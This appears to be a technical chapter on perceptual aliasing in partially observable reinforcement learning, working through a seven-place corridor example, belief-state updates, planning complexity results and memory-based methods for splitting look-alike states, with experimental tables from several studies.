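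At s3, the agent estimates that stepping back to X is worth 0.8 × 2688 = 2151 and stepping forward to D is worth 0.8 × 2151 = 1720. The true values are 1638 and 2560. If the agent acts on its estimates, it turns back at s3. At s2 it observes X, where its estimates still favor moving right, so it returns to s3 and turns back again. Crook (2006), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Learning in a State of Confusion*, illustrates this policy. An agent following it never reaches the goal from s0, s1, s2 or s3, but does from the other three places.

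Changing the proportion of visits at s5 would not remove this error. A one-step learner that moves right estimates the value of s4 only from the value of X, so it always values s4 at 0.8 times the value of X. As long as the value of X is positive, going back to X looks better than going on to s4.

Whitehead and Ballard call the false peak at s2 an "aberrational maximum" and describe it as an attractor for nearby states. The agent is drawn to s2 because it looks like s5, which really is close to the goal. The estimate for X includes the success that often follows from s5, but stepping back from s3 can only lead to s2.

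Bootstrapping can also hide a difference in value between places the agent can tell apart. Singh and colleagues give an example from Sutton in which two such places each lead to a different state, but the two states look identical. One of these states then gives a reward of 2 and the other gives none. A one-step learner assigns both places the same value, because both lead to the same observation with no immediate reward. It therefore has no reason to prefer the route that leads to the reward.

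### Loops and reversals

In a world without randomness, an agent with a fixed, deterministic, memoryless policy will repeat the same moves forever if it ever returns to an earlier world state. It therefore either reaches its goal without visiting any state twice or never reaches it. This is why a small error in value can turn a perfect policy into one that never reaches the goal from some starting places.

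An agent that is still learning may escape temporarily. As it moves back and forth between s2 and s3, it updates X towards 0.8 times the estimate for s3, and s3 towards 0.8 times the estimate for X. Both estimates shrink because no reward arrives. The estimate for going forward at s3 doesn't change, because the agent isn't trying that action. Eventually going forward has the higher estimate, and the agent walks through s5 to the goal. Its visits to s5 then raise the estimate for X again, which can make s2 attractive again. Whitehead and Ballard conclude that the system keeps switching policies without settling, because each policy changes how often the agent visits s5.

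Under aliasing, what an agent learns about a fixed world depends on how it behaves during training. Singh and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour determines the weight of each aliased state in the average it learns. Without aliasing, Q-learning arrives at the same values however the agent behaves in training, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

### Learning from later rewards

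One remedy is to wait for the full return. In the corridor, the estimate for X is then 3024, the average of 2048 and 4000. This is still wrong for both s2 and s5, but the error no longer spreads. The estimate for s4 is its true value of 3200, which is higher than the estimate for X, so going forward from s3 looks better.

The margin is narrow if the agent chooses by comparing the values of neighbouring places. If trials start equally often at each of the seven places, the agent passes through s5 twice as often as s2, and the average for X rises to 3349, above the 3200 for s4. The agent would then turn back at s3 again. It avoids this error if it records full returns separately for each action, because the comparison then doesn't involve the value of X. Stepping left at s3 and then always moving right takes six moves to reach the goal and returns 1638, while stepping right takes four moves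 and returns 2560.

Eligibility traces are a compromise between one-step updates and full returns. The agent keeps a score, or trace, for each recent choice. The score starts at 1 when the agent makes the choice and is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When an outcome is better or worse than expected, the agent corrects its estimates for all recent choices in proportion to their scores. With γ and λ both at 0.9, the choice to move right at s3 still has a score of 0.81³, or about 0.53, when the agent enters the goal three moves later. The reward therefore affects the estimate for that choice directly, without passing through the estimate for X.

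Setting λ to 0 gives one-step learning, and setting it to 1 gives full returns. For the corridor with a discount factor of 0.8 and every trial starting at s0, the estimates settle where

V(X) = 2000 + 0.32 V(D),

V(D) = 0.8(1 − λ)V(X) + 3200λ.

By this arithmetic, s4 overtakes X when λ exceeds about 0.69. Loch and Singh suggest that each problem may have a minimum λ that lets the agent look past the ambiguous observations to clearer evidence. They leave the analysis to future work.

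Loch and Singh tested traces with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the estimate for the action the agent takes next rather than the action that looks best. The version with traces is called SARSA(λ). With λ at 0.9, it found Littman's 416-step policy for Sutton's grid. It also found the best deterministic memoryless policies for the spacecraft and for Parr and Russell's grid, which they confirmed by evaluating every alternative.

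Loch and Singh's fourth task was an office with 89 states and sensors that were correct only 70 percent of the time. There were too many policies to check them all, so they compared their memoryless policy with the policies that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling had found with memory-based methods. Memory does not help an agent that cannot learn to use it well, and here the memoryless policy reached the goal more often. It did so within 251 steps in 77 percent of trials, compared with 58.6 percent for the best of the earlier policies, although that policy had a shorter median time, at 51 steps compared with 73.

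However, traces don't remove local impairment. When Loch and Singh let the agent choose actions using its last two observations instead of only the latest, its average reward in Parr and Russell's grid rose from 0.024 to 0.112. In the spacecraft task, using three observations raised it from 1.02 to 1.80. The agent without memory had already learned the best memoryless policy in both tasks, so the extra reward came from the added information.

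### How often the errors occur

Loch and Singh show one learning curve per task, so their curves don't show how often a run fails. Crook and Hayes repeated each experiment 100 times, with a million learning steps in each run. They compared one-step Q-learning and SARSA with versions that use traces (for Q-learning, this is Watkins's Q(λ)). To explore, the agent at first chose a random action 20 percent of the time, and this rate fell steadily to zero over the first 200,000 steps. After every 1000 steps, Crook and Hayes tested the current policy from every starting place and counted it as a failure if it took more than 1000 steps from any of them.

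When the agent knew its exact position in Sutton's grid, all four methods learned the best route within about 50,000 steps. When it could sense only the eight surrounding squares, the 100 runs of each method ended as follows:

| Method | Best memoryless policy (416 steps) | Reaches the goal from everywhere, but more slowly | Fails from at least one start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 0 | 64 | 36 |
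| Q-learning | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| SARSA(λ), λ = 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Watkins's Q(λ), λ = 0.9 | 48 | 22 | 30 |

Traces improved the successful policies much more than they reduced the number of failures. Q-learning without traces reached the goal from everywhere in 81 runs, and SARSA(λ), which uses traces, did so in 80. But neither method without traces ever found the best memoryless policy, which takes 416 steps in total. Their successful policies averaged 457 steps for SARSA and 487 for Q-learning, about 10 and 17 percent longer. They also needed about 100,000 learning steps to produce their first successful policies, whereas both methods with traces had produced some of the best memoryless policies within 6000.

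Watkins's Q(λ) was less stable than the others. On average, about 12 of its 100 policies switched between the slower successful class and another class from one test to the next. For both one-step methods, no more than three policies changed between success and failure at a time. A total can therefore stay steady while individual agents keep changing their behaviour.

The effect of λ was also less clear than the corridor arithmetic suggests. Crook and Hayes tried values down to 0.001 on Sutton's grid, and all of them eventually led to a similar average number of steps, though the smallest took 800,000 learning steps to get there. A higher λ clearly made learning faster, but the experiment showed no sign of a minimum λ.

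### Why exploration brings the errors back

Crook and Hayes found that just over 65 percent of runs learned the optimal policy for the corridor, with either Q-learning or SARSA. This was surprising because Whitehead had designed the corridor to show the effect of aliasing and claimed that "1-step Q-learning cannot learn the optimal policy for this task". The successful runs reached the optimal policy after about 300,000 steps, and it remained stable. With traces, all runs had the optimal policy by the first test, after 1000 steps.

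Yet on average the two one-step methods did worse than an agent that moved at random. This can happen because the policy that shuttles between s2 and s3 fails from four of the seven starting places, which gives it a total of 4006 steps under the limit of 1000 per start. The optimal total is 28, and a random walker needs a calculated average of 280. If a third of the runs fail in this way, the average is far above 280 even when the other two thirds are optimal. The average alone would not show that some runs succeeded and others failed completely.

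This success depended on ending exploration. When Crook and Hayes kept the rate of random actions at 1 percent throughout, the number of optimal Q-learning policies kept rising and falling. They conclude that Whitehead's argument about instability holds as long as the agent sometimes explores, but that a one-step learner can settle on a good policy after exploration stops.

The corridor values suggest why. An agent that always moves right never steps back at s3, so its estimate for stepping back stays where it was when exploration ended. If that estimate is low enough, the agent keeps the good policy. But an occasional random step back moves the estimate towards its false value of 2151, which is higher than the 1720 for going forward. (Crook and Hayes used a discount factor of 0.9, which changes the figures but not the direction of the error.) The good policy thus survives because the agent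 stops collecting misleading evidence. An agent that must keep exploring because its world may change doesn't have this protection.

Exploration can also mislead an aliased agent because trying an action once doesn't measure the value of adopting it as a rule. The problem resembles the dispute over the absent-minded driver. Suppose the goal is at s3 and the agent's policy is to step right at X. If it tries stepping left once at s2, it goes to s1, comes back and then steps right to the goal, which adds only two moves. But a memoryless policy cannot step left just once, so if the agent adopted "left" as its rule for X, it would shuttle between s1 and s2 forever.

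Crook's remedy is "consistent exploration", in which the agent acts as though its policy had already changed to include the action it is testing. *Consistent exploration improves convergence of reinforcement learning on POMDPs* (Crook and Hayes, 2007) reports that CEQ(λ), an algorithm based on this idea, outperformed SARSA(λ) on a set of randomly generated tasks. However, Crook's thesis includes examples in which CEQ(λ) never settles on one policy while exploration continues.

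## How much must an agent remember, and how hard is that to work out?

In the corridor, an agent can often tell s2 from s5 by remembering only its previous observation. An agent that always moves right sees B at s1 just before it reaches s2, and D at s4 just before it reaches s5. If it remembers which one it saw, it knows where it is. An agent that starts a trial at X has nothing to remember and must move to find out. A step to the right leads to C from s2 and to E from s5. An agent can handle both cases with one rule by tracking its belief state, which is the probability of each world state given the history.

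### How to update a belief

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It first uses the transition probabilities T to predict where the action has taken it. It then multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability O that this state would produce o. Finally, it divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, write the new probability of state s′ as

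b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all previous states s, and Pr(o | a, b) is the total probability of the observation.

An agent that knows it is at s1 and moves right predicts s2 with probability 1. Observing X fits this prediction, so its belief in s2 stays at 1, even though X alone would fit s5 equally well. An agent that starts at X with a belief of 1/2 in each of s2 and s5 predicts s3 and s6 with probability 1/2 each after moving right. If it then observes C, the weight of s3 is 1/2 × 1 and the weight of s6 is 1/2 × 0. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a belief of 1 in s3.

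If the goal is at s3, an agent that starts at X may need extra moves to find out where it is. If it steps right from s2, it reaches the goal in one move. If it steps right from s5, it arrives at s6, recognizes the place and walks back to the goal, which takes four moves in all. The average is 2.5 moves, compared with 1.5 for an agent that can see where it is and 3.5 for the memoryless agent that tosses a fair coin.

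With a noisy sensor, the belief changes gradually. Cassandra and colleagues describe a player who faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Each time the player listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If the player starts out thinking the two sides equally likely and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and a sound from the right brings it back to 0.85. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of sounds from each side, so the player can remember that one number instead of the whole list of sounds. Five sounds from the left and three from the right, for example, leave the same belief as two from the left.

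### Why the belief is enough

The player loses nothing by forgetting the list. In a POMDP, what happens next depends only on the current state and later actions. If two histories give the same belief, they also give the same probabilities for all later observations and rewards, whatever the agent does, so the agent can't increase its expected reward by treating them differently.

Cassandra and colleagues use this fact to turn a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its average reward over the original states, weighted by belief, Σ b(s)R(s, a). The best policy for this MDP is also the best for the POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues base their 1998 article on the same step. Although the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the agent cannot increase it by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, because the update rule determines those beliefs.

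This guarantee depends on a correct model. If T or O is wrong, the same rule can make the agent confident that it is somewhere it isn't. A belief also needs a probability for every world state. That is impractical for a robot whose world includes every object in a building, so neural networks can at best approximate the belief.

An agent can often follow the best policy while remembering much less than its full belief. One of Cassandra and colleagues' examples is a row of four places, numbered 0 to 3, with a goal at place 2. The agent can observe only whether it is at the goal. When it leaves the goal, it moves to one of the other three places at random, so its belief is 1/3 for each. If it steps right without finding the goal, it must be at 1, having come from 0, or at 3, having bumped into the wall. If it steps right again without success, it must be at 3, and a step left takes it to the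 goal. The best policy is "right, right, left", stopping when it reaches the goal, and the agent needs to remember only how far it has got in this sequence.

In another example, the agent starts somewhere on a 4 by 4 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner. All the other squares look the same. The best policy alternates between moving down and moving right. The agent's belief changes as it moves, but it needs only one bit of memory to choose its actions, as in the two-state problem. So the best policy doesn't always require a belief state, although a belief state is always sufficient.

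### How far back, and how much?

The memory a task needs can be measured in two ways. One is how far back the agent must look. *Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, defines a task's memory length as the smallest k for which the last k steps and the current observation determine the expert's choice as well as the entire history does. A policy faces a "memory problem" when the memory length exceeds the number of past steps it receives as input.

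The corridor with the goal at s3 has a memory length of one step. Suppose instead that the delivery robot reads "left" or "right" on a sign and then drives 200 steps to the junction, seeing nothing on the way that repeats the message. The memory length is now 200, and a window of 199 steps is no better than none. Yet the robot could do the task by storing the message in a single bit of memory.

Because the definition covers every case, however rare, the memory length can be infinite. Suppose people sometimes block the robot at one of the two look-alike junctions, and its view doesn't change while it waits. If the way stays blocked with probability 1/2 at each step, the wait can outlast any fixed window. But a window of ten steps would still include the last clue from before the junction in all but about one case in a thousand. A belief state would keep the clue however long the robot waited.

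The other measure is how much the agent must store. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that rewrite their memories, gives a simple limit. An agent sees a cue and later reaches a junction with N exits. Exactly one exit is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and the view at the junction gives no hint. If the agent's memory can take M different values, its chance of choosing correctly is at most M/N, or 1 if M is larger than N.

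To see why, let a(m) be the exit the agent chooses when its memory has the value m. The agent is right only if its memory has some value m and the correct exit is a(m). For each m, the probability of both is at most the probability that the correct exit is a(m), which is 1/N. Adding this up over all M memory values shows that the agent is right with probability at most M/N. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a random rule is an average of fixed rules that all obey this limit.

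For a junction with eight exits, the limits are as follows:

| Memory | Values (M) | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 bit | 2 | 25% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 50% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 100% |

An agent with two bits of memory can reach its limit by grouping the eight cues into four pairs. It always remembers the right pair and chooses the right exit half the time. N is the number of different correct choices, so if eight signs stand for only two turns, N is 2 and one bit is enough. The limit also assumes that each exit is equally likely to be correct. If the same exit were correct in 90 percent of runs, an agent without memory could succeed 90 percent of the time by always choosing it.

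This limit rarely restricts a modern neural network, whose memory consists of hundreds of numbers and can be in far more than eight states. If such a network fails at an eight-way junction, the cause is more likely what it has learned to store than a lack of memory.

An agent may need more memory when later observations change the answer. Shchendrigin and colleagues place markers called runes between the cue and a junction with two exits. An "invert" rune swaps the correct exit. The agent can handle any number of these by flipping one stored bit, so two memory states are enough. If a "reset" rune, which restores the original answer, is added, the agent needs four states because it must remember both the original answer and the current one. With runes that invert the answer, cancel the next rune or repeat the last one, the agent needs ten states if the runes can come in any order, although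 it still chooses between only two exits.

### The cost of planning

Updating a belief takes little computation, about S² multiplications per step for S states. Working out the best action for every belief that might arise is harder. An agent with two actions and two possible observations can have 4²⁰ different histories after 20 steps, or about 1.1 trillion.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed how much harder planning becomes when the agent cannot see the state. For an MDP, the time needed to find the best policy grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a POMDP with a finite horizon (a fixed number of steps), the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest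 in this class, which includes every problem in NP. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because the plan is a single list of actions that doesn't branch on what the agent observes.

Aliasing alone is enough to make planning this hard, even without noise in the observations. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) point out in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that the 1987 result holds even when a given state always produces the same observation.

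Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy efficiently, even after unlimited time to prepare. Part of the obstacle is the size of the policy. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that some of the best policies have no reasonably short description, unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different turn out to be the same. The worst case is still hard even if the agent accepts a policy that falls short of the best by a fixed amount.

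If the run never ends, no program can decide, for every POMDP and every target value, whether some policy exceeds the target. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). Their proof adapts an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and accept it with some probability. No program can always tell whether such a machine accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. If an agent observes nothing useful, its plan is such a string, with actions as the symbols.

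This is less of a problem when the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.00001, so a program can ignore rewards beyond some point and still compute the best value as accurately as we like. It can then tell whether the best value is above or below the target, unless the two are exactly equal. In that case it never finishes, because no finite accuracy rules out a tiny difference. Without discounting, distant rewards count in full, so the program can't ignore them.

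Small problems can also be much easier than the worst case. Cassandra and colleagues developed a planning method, the Witness algorithm, and tried it on several such problems. Most of the best policies needed no more than 30 memory states. The largest problem had 23 world states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and it took the algorithm under half an hour to find a policy with 4 memory states.

### When a short memory is nearly enough

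A short window served the waiting robot well in all but rare cases, which suggests a way around these results. Golowich and colleagues prove that something similar holds whenever every observation is at least somewhat informative. A problem is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs, the predicted probabilities of observations differ by at least γ times the difference between the beliefs, where both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability. For example, γ is 1/2 for a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise.

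Under this condition, an agent with a wrong belief corrects it quickly. If one agent starts with the correct probabilities, another starts with all states equally likely, and both then have the same actions and observations, their beliefs converge exponentially fast on average. What an agent saw long ago therefore makes little difference, and it can compute a good belief from a recent window of actions and observations. The required window grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of steps. Sensor quality has a stronger effect. The main bound is proportional to 1/γ⁴, so a sensor with half the γ may need a window 16 times as long.

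A planner that considers only such windows runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponential time. Golowich and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in general, assuming that the true-or-false puzzles from the discussion of memoryless policies take exponential time to solve.

The corridor doesn't meet their condition. An agent certain it is in s2 and an agent certain it is in s5 have beliefs as different as two beliefs can be, but both expect to observe X, so γ is 0. Any exact aliasing also makes γ 0, and Golowich and colleagues note that γ must be 0 whenever there are more states than observations.

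Dobson and colleagues replace this condition with one that allows exact aliasing. A problem is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly random, for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ in every state. In the corridor, the agent can identify its state from every observation except X, where it guesses s2 or s5 with equal probability, so ρ is 1/2. If no observation comes from more than m states, ρ is at least 1/m.

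When ρ is 1/2, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is at most 1 in 1024. The agent could compute its exact belief by starting from a correct guess and updating on the steps since then, but it doesn't know which of its recent guesses was correct. The planner therefore keeps a window of recent steps and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. This small summary is enough to plan in quasipolynomial time.

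The summary can preserve information from a clue that has left the window, which the window alone cannot do. During a long wait at one of the look-alike junctions, every guess is a coin toss, and the only real clue may no longer be in the window. But if the robot knows from that clue that it is at the first junction, only guesses that named the first junction can have been correct, so the probabilities attached to the guesses preserve that information. Dobson and colleagues emphasize that the belief may still depend on the entire history.

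In 1996, Burago and colleagues had already given a fast approximate planning method for sensors without noise, as long as only a few states share each observation. The new result also allows noise and includes γ-observable problems as a special case. It is easier to apply, too, because a computer can find the best ρ quickly, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Its guarantee weakens as more states look alike, because the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ. The exponent is 50 times as large when 100 states look alike as when two do.

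### Learning an unknown world

All these planning methods start from a known model. An agent that has to learn the model by acting faces a separate difficulty. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a combination lock. At each step the agent is in a "good" or a "bad" state, and the two look identical until the end. One action keeps it in the good state, and any other moves it to the bad state for the rest of the run. It earns a reward of 1 only if it finishes in the good state.

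With four actions and ten choices, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or 1,048,576. A failed run shows that one sequence was wrong but not where the mistake was, so the agent can only keep trying sequences and needs about half a million runs on average. If it could see whether it was in the good or the bad state, it would notice each mistake at once and need to rule out at most three actions at each choice, which takes no more than 30 failed runs. More generally, *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the experience needed to learn an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of steps, while hidden states can make it grow exponentially.

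An agent that knows the combination can open the lock easily by following the list. The lock is also ρ-decodable with ρ = 1/2, because only two states are possible at each step. A problem can therefore be easy to plan for and still take an enormous number of trials to learn.

Liu and colleagues rule out such cases with their "weakly revealing" condition. They write the observation probabilities as a matrix with one column for each state and one row for each observation. In the simplest version, no column can be a weighted combination of the others. To make this robust, they require the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least some positive number α. The smaller that singular value is, the more the matrix can shrink the difference between two beliefs when it turns them into predictions about observations.

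Exact aliasing breaks the condition because it makes two columns identical. The table gives the probabilities for s2 and s5, first for one observation and then for two observations separated by a move to the right.

| What the agent observes | If it starts at s2 | If it starts at s5 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| X, then C | 1 | 0 |
| X, then E | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the one-step matrix for these two places. It gives the same prediction whether the agent is certain it is in s2 or certain it is in s5, so its smallest singular value is 0. The other two rows form a two-step matrix with independent columns and a smallest singular value of 1. The whole corridor cannot meet the one-step condition either, because its seven places have only six observations, but it meets the two-step condition because moving right from each place gives a different pair of observations. Liu and colleagues call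 a problem m-step weakly revealing if sequences of m observations, with actions between them, meet the condition.

Observations may not reveal how likely each state is, even when every pair of states looks different. Suppose that state 1 always shows red, state 2 always shows blue, and state 3 shows each colour half the time. No two states have the same colour probabilities, but those of state 3 are the average of the other two. An equal chance of being in state 1 or state 2 therefore gives the same colour probabilities as certainly being in state 3. Golowich and colleagues found that planning also stays hard in the worst case under a condition that only compares pairs of states.

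For weakly revealing problems, Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a moderate number of runs. Their method keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. From these, it picks the model that predicts the highest achievable reward and follows that model's best policy for one run. If the reward is lower than predicted, the new data help rule the model out. In the m-step version, the agent stops following the policy at different points and acts at random to gather evidence about the hidden states it has reached.

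Learning can take many more runs when an agent must wait several steps for evidence. The guarantee for this method allows the number of runs to grow as a power of Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and Liu and colleagues prove that some m-step problems need at least about Aᵐ⁻¹ runs whatever the method. With four actions, Aᵐ⁻¹ is only 4 when two observations are enough, as in the corridor, but over a million when eleven are needed. The method also reduces the number of runs by using more computing time, because choosing the most promising model means solving a planning problem that is intractable in general.

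Some tasks let the agent choose to measure the hidden state directly, such as by ordering a medical test. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) proves that these problems are two-step weakly revealing when the reward depends only on the part of the state that the agent always observes. The number of runs needed to learn a good policy then grows only polynomially with the problem's size, even if measuring does some harm later. The agent still has to learn when a measurement is worth that harm.

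## How can an agent discover that two look-alike situations are different?

An agent in the corridor can discover that X stands for two places by recording what it observes before and after X. Moving right from X always leads to C when the agent has just come from B, and to E when it has just come from D. If X were a single place, the observation before it would make no difference to what comes next.

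Several methods use this kind of evidence to give s2 and s5 separate internal states. These methods need some memory because they tell the places apart by how the agent got there. Alternatively, the agent can look again, in case another view shows a difference that the first did not.

### Splitting a state that behaves in two ways

Chrisman's perceptual distinctions approach gives the agent a predictive model as well as a policy. The agent uses the model to keep track of things it can't currently see, such as a battery charger behind it. The model is a POMDP, but the agent starts out knowing neither the probabilities nor which states it needs to distinguish, and has to learn both from experience.

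In the corridor, the agent could start with one internal state for each observation. Its model would then predict that moving right from X leads to C or E with probability 1/2 each. Suppose the agent makes this move ten times after B and always reaches C, then makes it ten times after D and always reaches E. If the prediction were correct in both contexts, the chance of these results would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The agent therefore splits X into two internal states, re-estimates the probabilities and repeats the test on the larger model. It can then base its actions on a belief about which internal state it is in.

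Noise slows this process, because a few surprising results may only be errors. In Chrisman's spacecraft task, some sensors gave wrong readings 30 percent of the time, and some actions failed 70 percent of the time. His method took almost 8000 steps to learn the task, as McCallum reports in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Splitting only where it affects reward

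A model built to predict every observation may use memory on differences that don't matter. If two identical stretches of hallway lead to different paintings, a test based on predicting observations will split them into separate states, even though a delivery robot has no use for the paintings. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) uses a different test, in which the agent splits a state only when this helps it predict future reward.

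The agent keeps a separate record for each way of entering a state. In each record, it calculates a confidence interval for every action, a range that probably contains the average discounted reward that follows the action. If the intervals for two ways of entering don't overlap, the agent gives them separate copies of the state. Otherwise they share one.

The corridor passes this test because moving right from X is worth 2048 after B and 4000 after D. A learner should split X, because confusing the two values made the one-step learner turn back from s3. McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, uses a maze to make the same point, that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it.

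The disadvantage is that the agent needs rewards before it can find any differences. An agent that has never reached the goal gets no reward after X, whichever way it came, so it has no reason to distinguish the two places. Chrisman's test can separate them at this stage because the observations that follow X differ. It also produces a model that would still be useful if the goal moved.

### Keeping the raw experience

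Both methods learn slowly, partly because they combine experiences before they know which ones belong together. Once an agent has averaged its visits to s2 and s5 into one estimate for X, it cannot separate them when it later splits X. McCallum's Nearest Sequence Memory avoids this by storing each action, observation and reward in order. To choose an action, the agent searches this record for the moments whose preceding steps have the longest match with its recent history. It averages the value estimates of the k best matches for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

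For example, suppose an agent has just passed through C and D on its way to X. Its recent history matches its earlier visits to s5 for several steps, but it matches its visits to s2, by way of A and B, only in the latest observation. The visits to s2 therefore have no influence if there are enough better matches. The agent doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps to remember.

McCallum compared this method with three earlier ones on tasks that their own designers had chosen. One of the three was a recurrent network, which carries a hidden vector from step to step.

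| Task | Earlier method | Nearest Sequence Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | Perceptual distinctions: almost 8000 steps | Under 1000 steps |
| Two mazes | Utile Distinction Memory: about 20 times as many steps | Learned both |
| Two other mazes | Utile Distinction Memory: not solved | Learned both |
| Robot fetching two cups | Recurrent network: about 100 trials | About 15 trials |

The faster method didn't always find the best policy, and in the spacecraft task its policy was slightly worse than the best one. McCallum thinks this is mainly because the method counts every mismatch between histories, even those irrelevant to reward. It also can't distinguish noise from a real difference between situations when similar histories have led to very different rewards.

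McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, therefore combined the stored record with the test for differences in reward. This method, Utile Suffix Memory, sorts the experiences into a tree, which Brafman and Shani describe in *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors*. The first level of branches separates experiences by the latest observation, the next by the action before it, the next by the observation before that, and so on. The leaves, where the branches end, are the agent's internal states. Below each leaf the agent keeps provisional branches, and it makes a branch permanent if a statistical test shows that the future rewards of the experiences in that branch differ from those of the leaf as a whole.

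In the corridor, the leaf for X has to grow by two levels. Knowing that the last action was "right" doesn't help, because the agent could have come from s1 or s4. The observation before that settles the question. The provisional branches must therefore extend at least two levels down, or the agent may see no reason to split. If the agent sometimes moves left as well, X can end up with four leaves, because the agent can enter each of the two places from either side. The other observations need no history, so the agent uses memory only where it has to. (U-Tree, which learned to drive on the simulated highway, extends the same idea to choosing which sensor readings to use.)

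Remembering more history helps an agent tell apart two places that look the same, but not when noisy sensors make one place look different on different visits. The tree then scatters experiences of that place over several branches, so the agent has less to learn from in each one. Brafman and Shani tested this in two mazes where the agent had four wall sensors. When each sensor was 90 percent accurate, all four were right only 66 percent of the time.

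Their remedy, Noisy Utile Suffix Memory, stores each experience under every observation that could have been the true one, weighted by its likelihood. If each of the four sensors is 90 percent accurate, the observation the agent received gets a weight of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and one that differs in a single sensor gets 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.07. The table shows the average reward per step in one of the mazes for this method and for SARSA(λ) with a fixed window of recent observations.

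| Accuracy of each sensor | Utile Suffix Memory | With weighted filing | SARSA(λ), window of 2 | SARSA(λ), window of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| 85% | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

A fixed window of the right length did as well as the tree when the sensors were perfect and better when they were poor. A window one observation too long did much worse in this maze, but only slightly worse in the other maze when the sensors were perfect. The tree's advantage is that it finds the right length itself. Weighted filing requires the agent to know how accurate its sensors are, and learning took longer with it.

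### Several copies of each observation

An agent can start with more internal states than it needs instead of adding them one at a time. George and colleagues did this in 2021 with clone-structured graphs, which give each observation a fixed number of copies, or clones. Each clone can produce only the observation it copies, so the agent only has to learn how actions lead from one clone to another. Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*.

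With two clones per observation, the corridor's six observations give twelve clones. The agent starts with a rough guess at the transition probabilities and uses it to estimate which clone was active at each step. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats both steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization. Each repetition makes the recorded sequence at least as probable under the model as it was before.

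The corridor shows why training favours separate clones. If one clone of X represents both places, the model can at best predict C and E with probability 1/2 each. Each trip from s0 to the goal includes one C and one E, so the model gives it a probability of 1/4. Ten trips then have a probability of about one in a million. If one clone follows B and leads to C, while the other follows D and leads to E, the model gives all ten trips a probability of 1. The agent ends up using seven of the twelve clones and discards the rest.

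Hidden-state models are hard to learn under aliasing, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report that fixing which observation each clone produces makes learning faster and more reliable. However, the designer has to provide enough clones. If three places look like X and need separate predictions, two clones of X are not enough. The method also assumes that a place always looks the same, which rules out the kind of noise that Brafman and Shani studied.

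The result is an explicit map, so if something blocks a passage, the agent can delete that link and plan another route without relearning everything. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also describe these graphs as a computational model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

An agent can only learn such a map from places it has visited, so a method called eFeX chooses where it goes next. eFeX uses the agent's current map to work out the most probable path the agent has taken so far. It then counts how often each action at each clone led to each destination, and calculates how much information the agent can expect to gain from one more try. It treats this expected information as a reward and plans a route towards it, so the agent can cross familiar ground to reach an unfamiliar area.

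When an action has two possible destinations and the agent starts with one imaginary visit to each, the first try gives it an average of 0.28 bits of information about their probabilities. After ten tries that all led to the same place, one more try gives an average of 0.05 bits, and after ten tries split equally between the two, 0.06 bits. After an equal split, the agent still can't predict the next outcome, but it already knows the probabilities well, so it doesn't waste time repeating the action.

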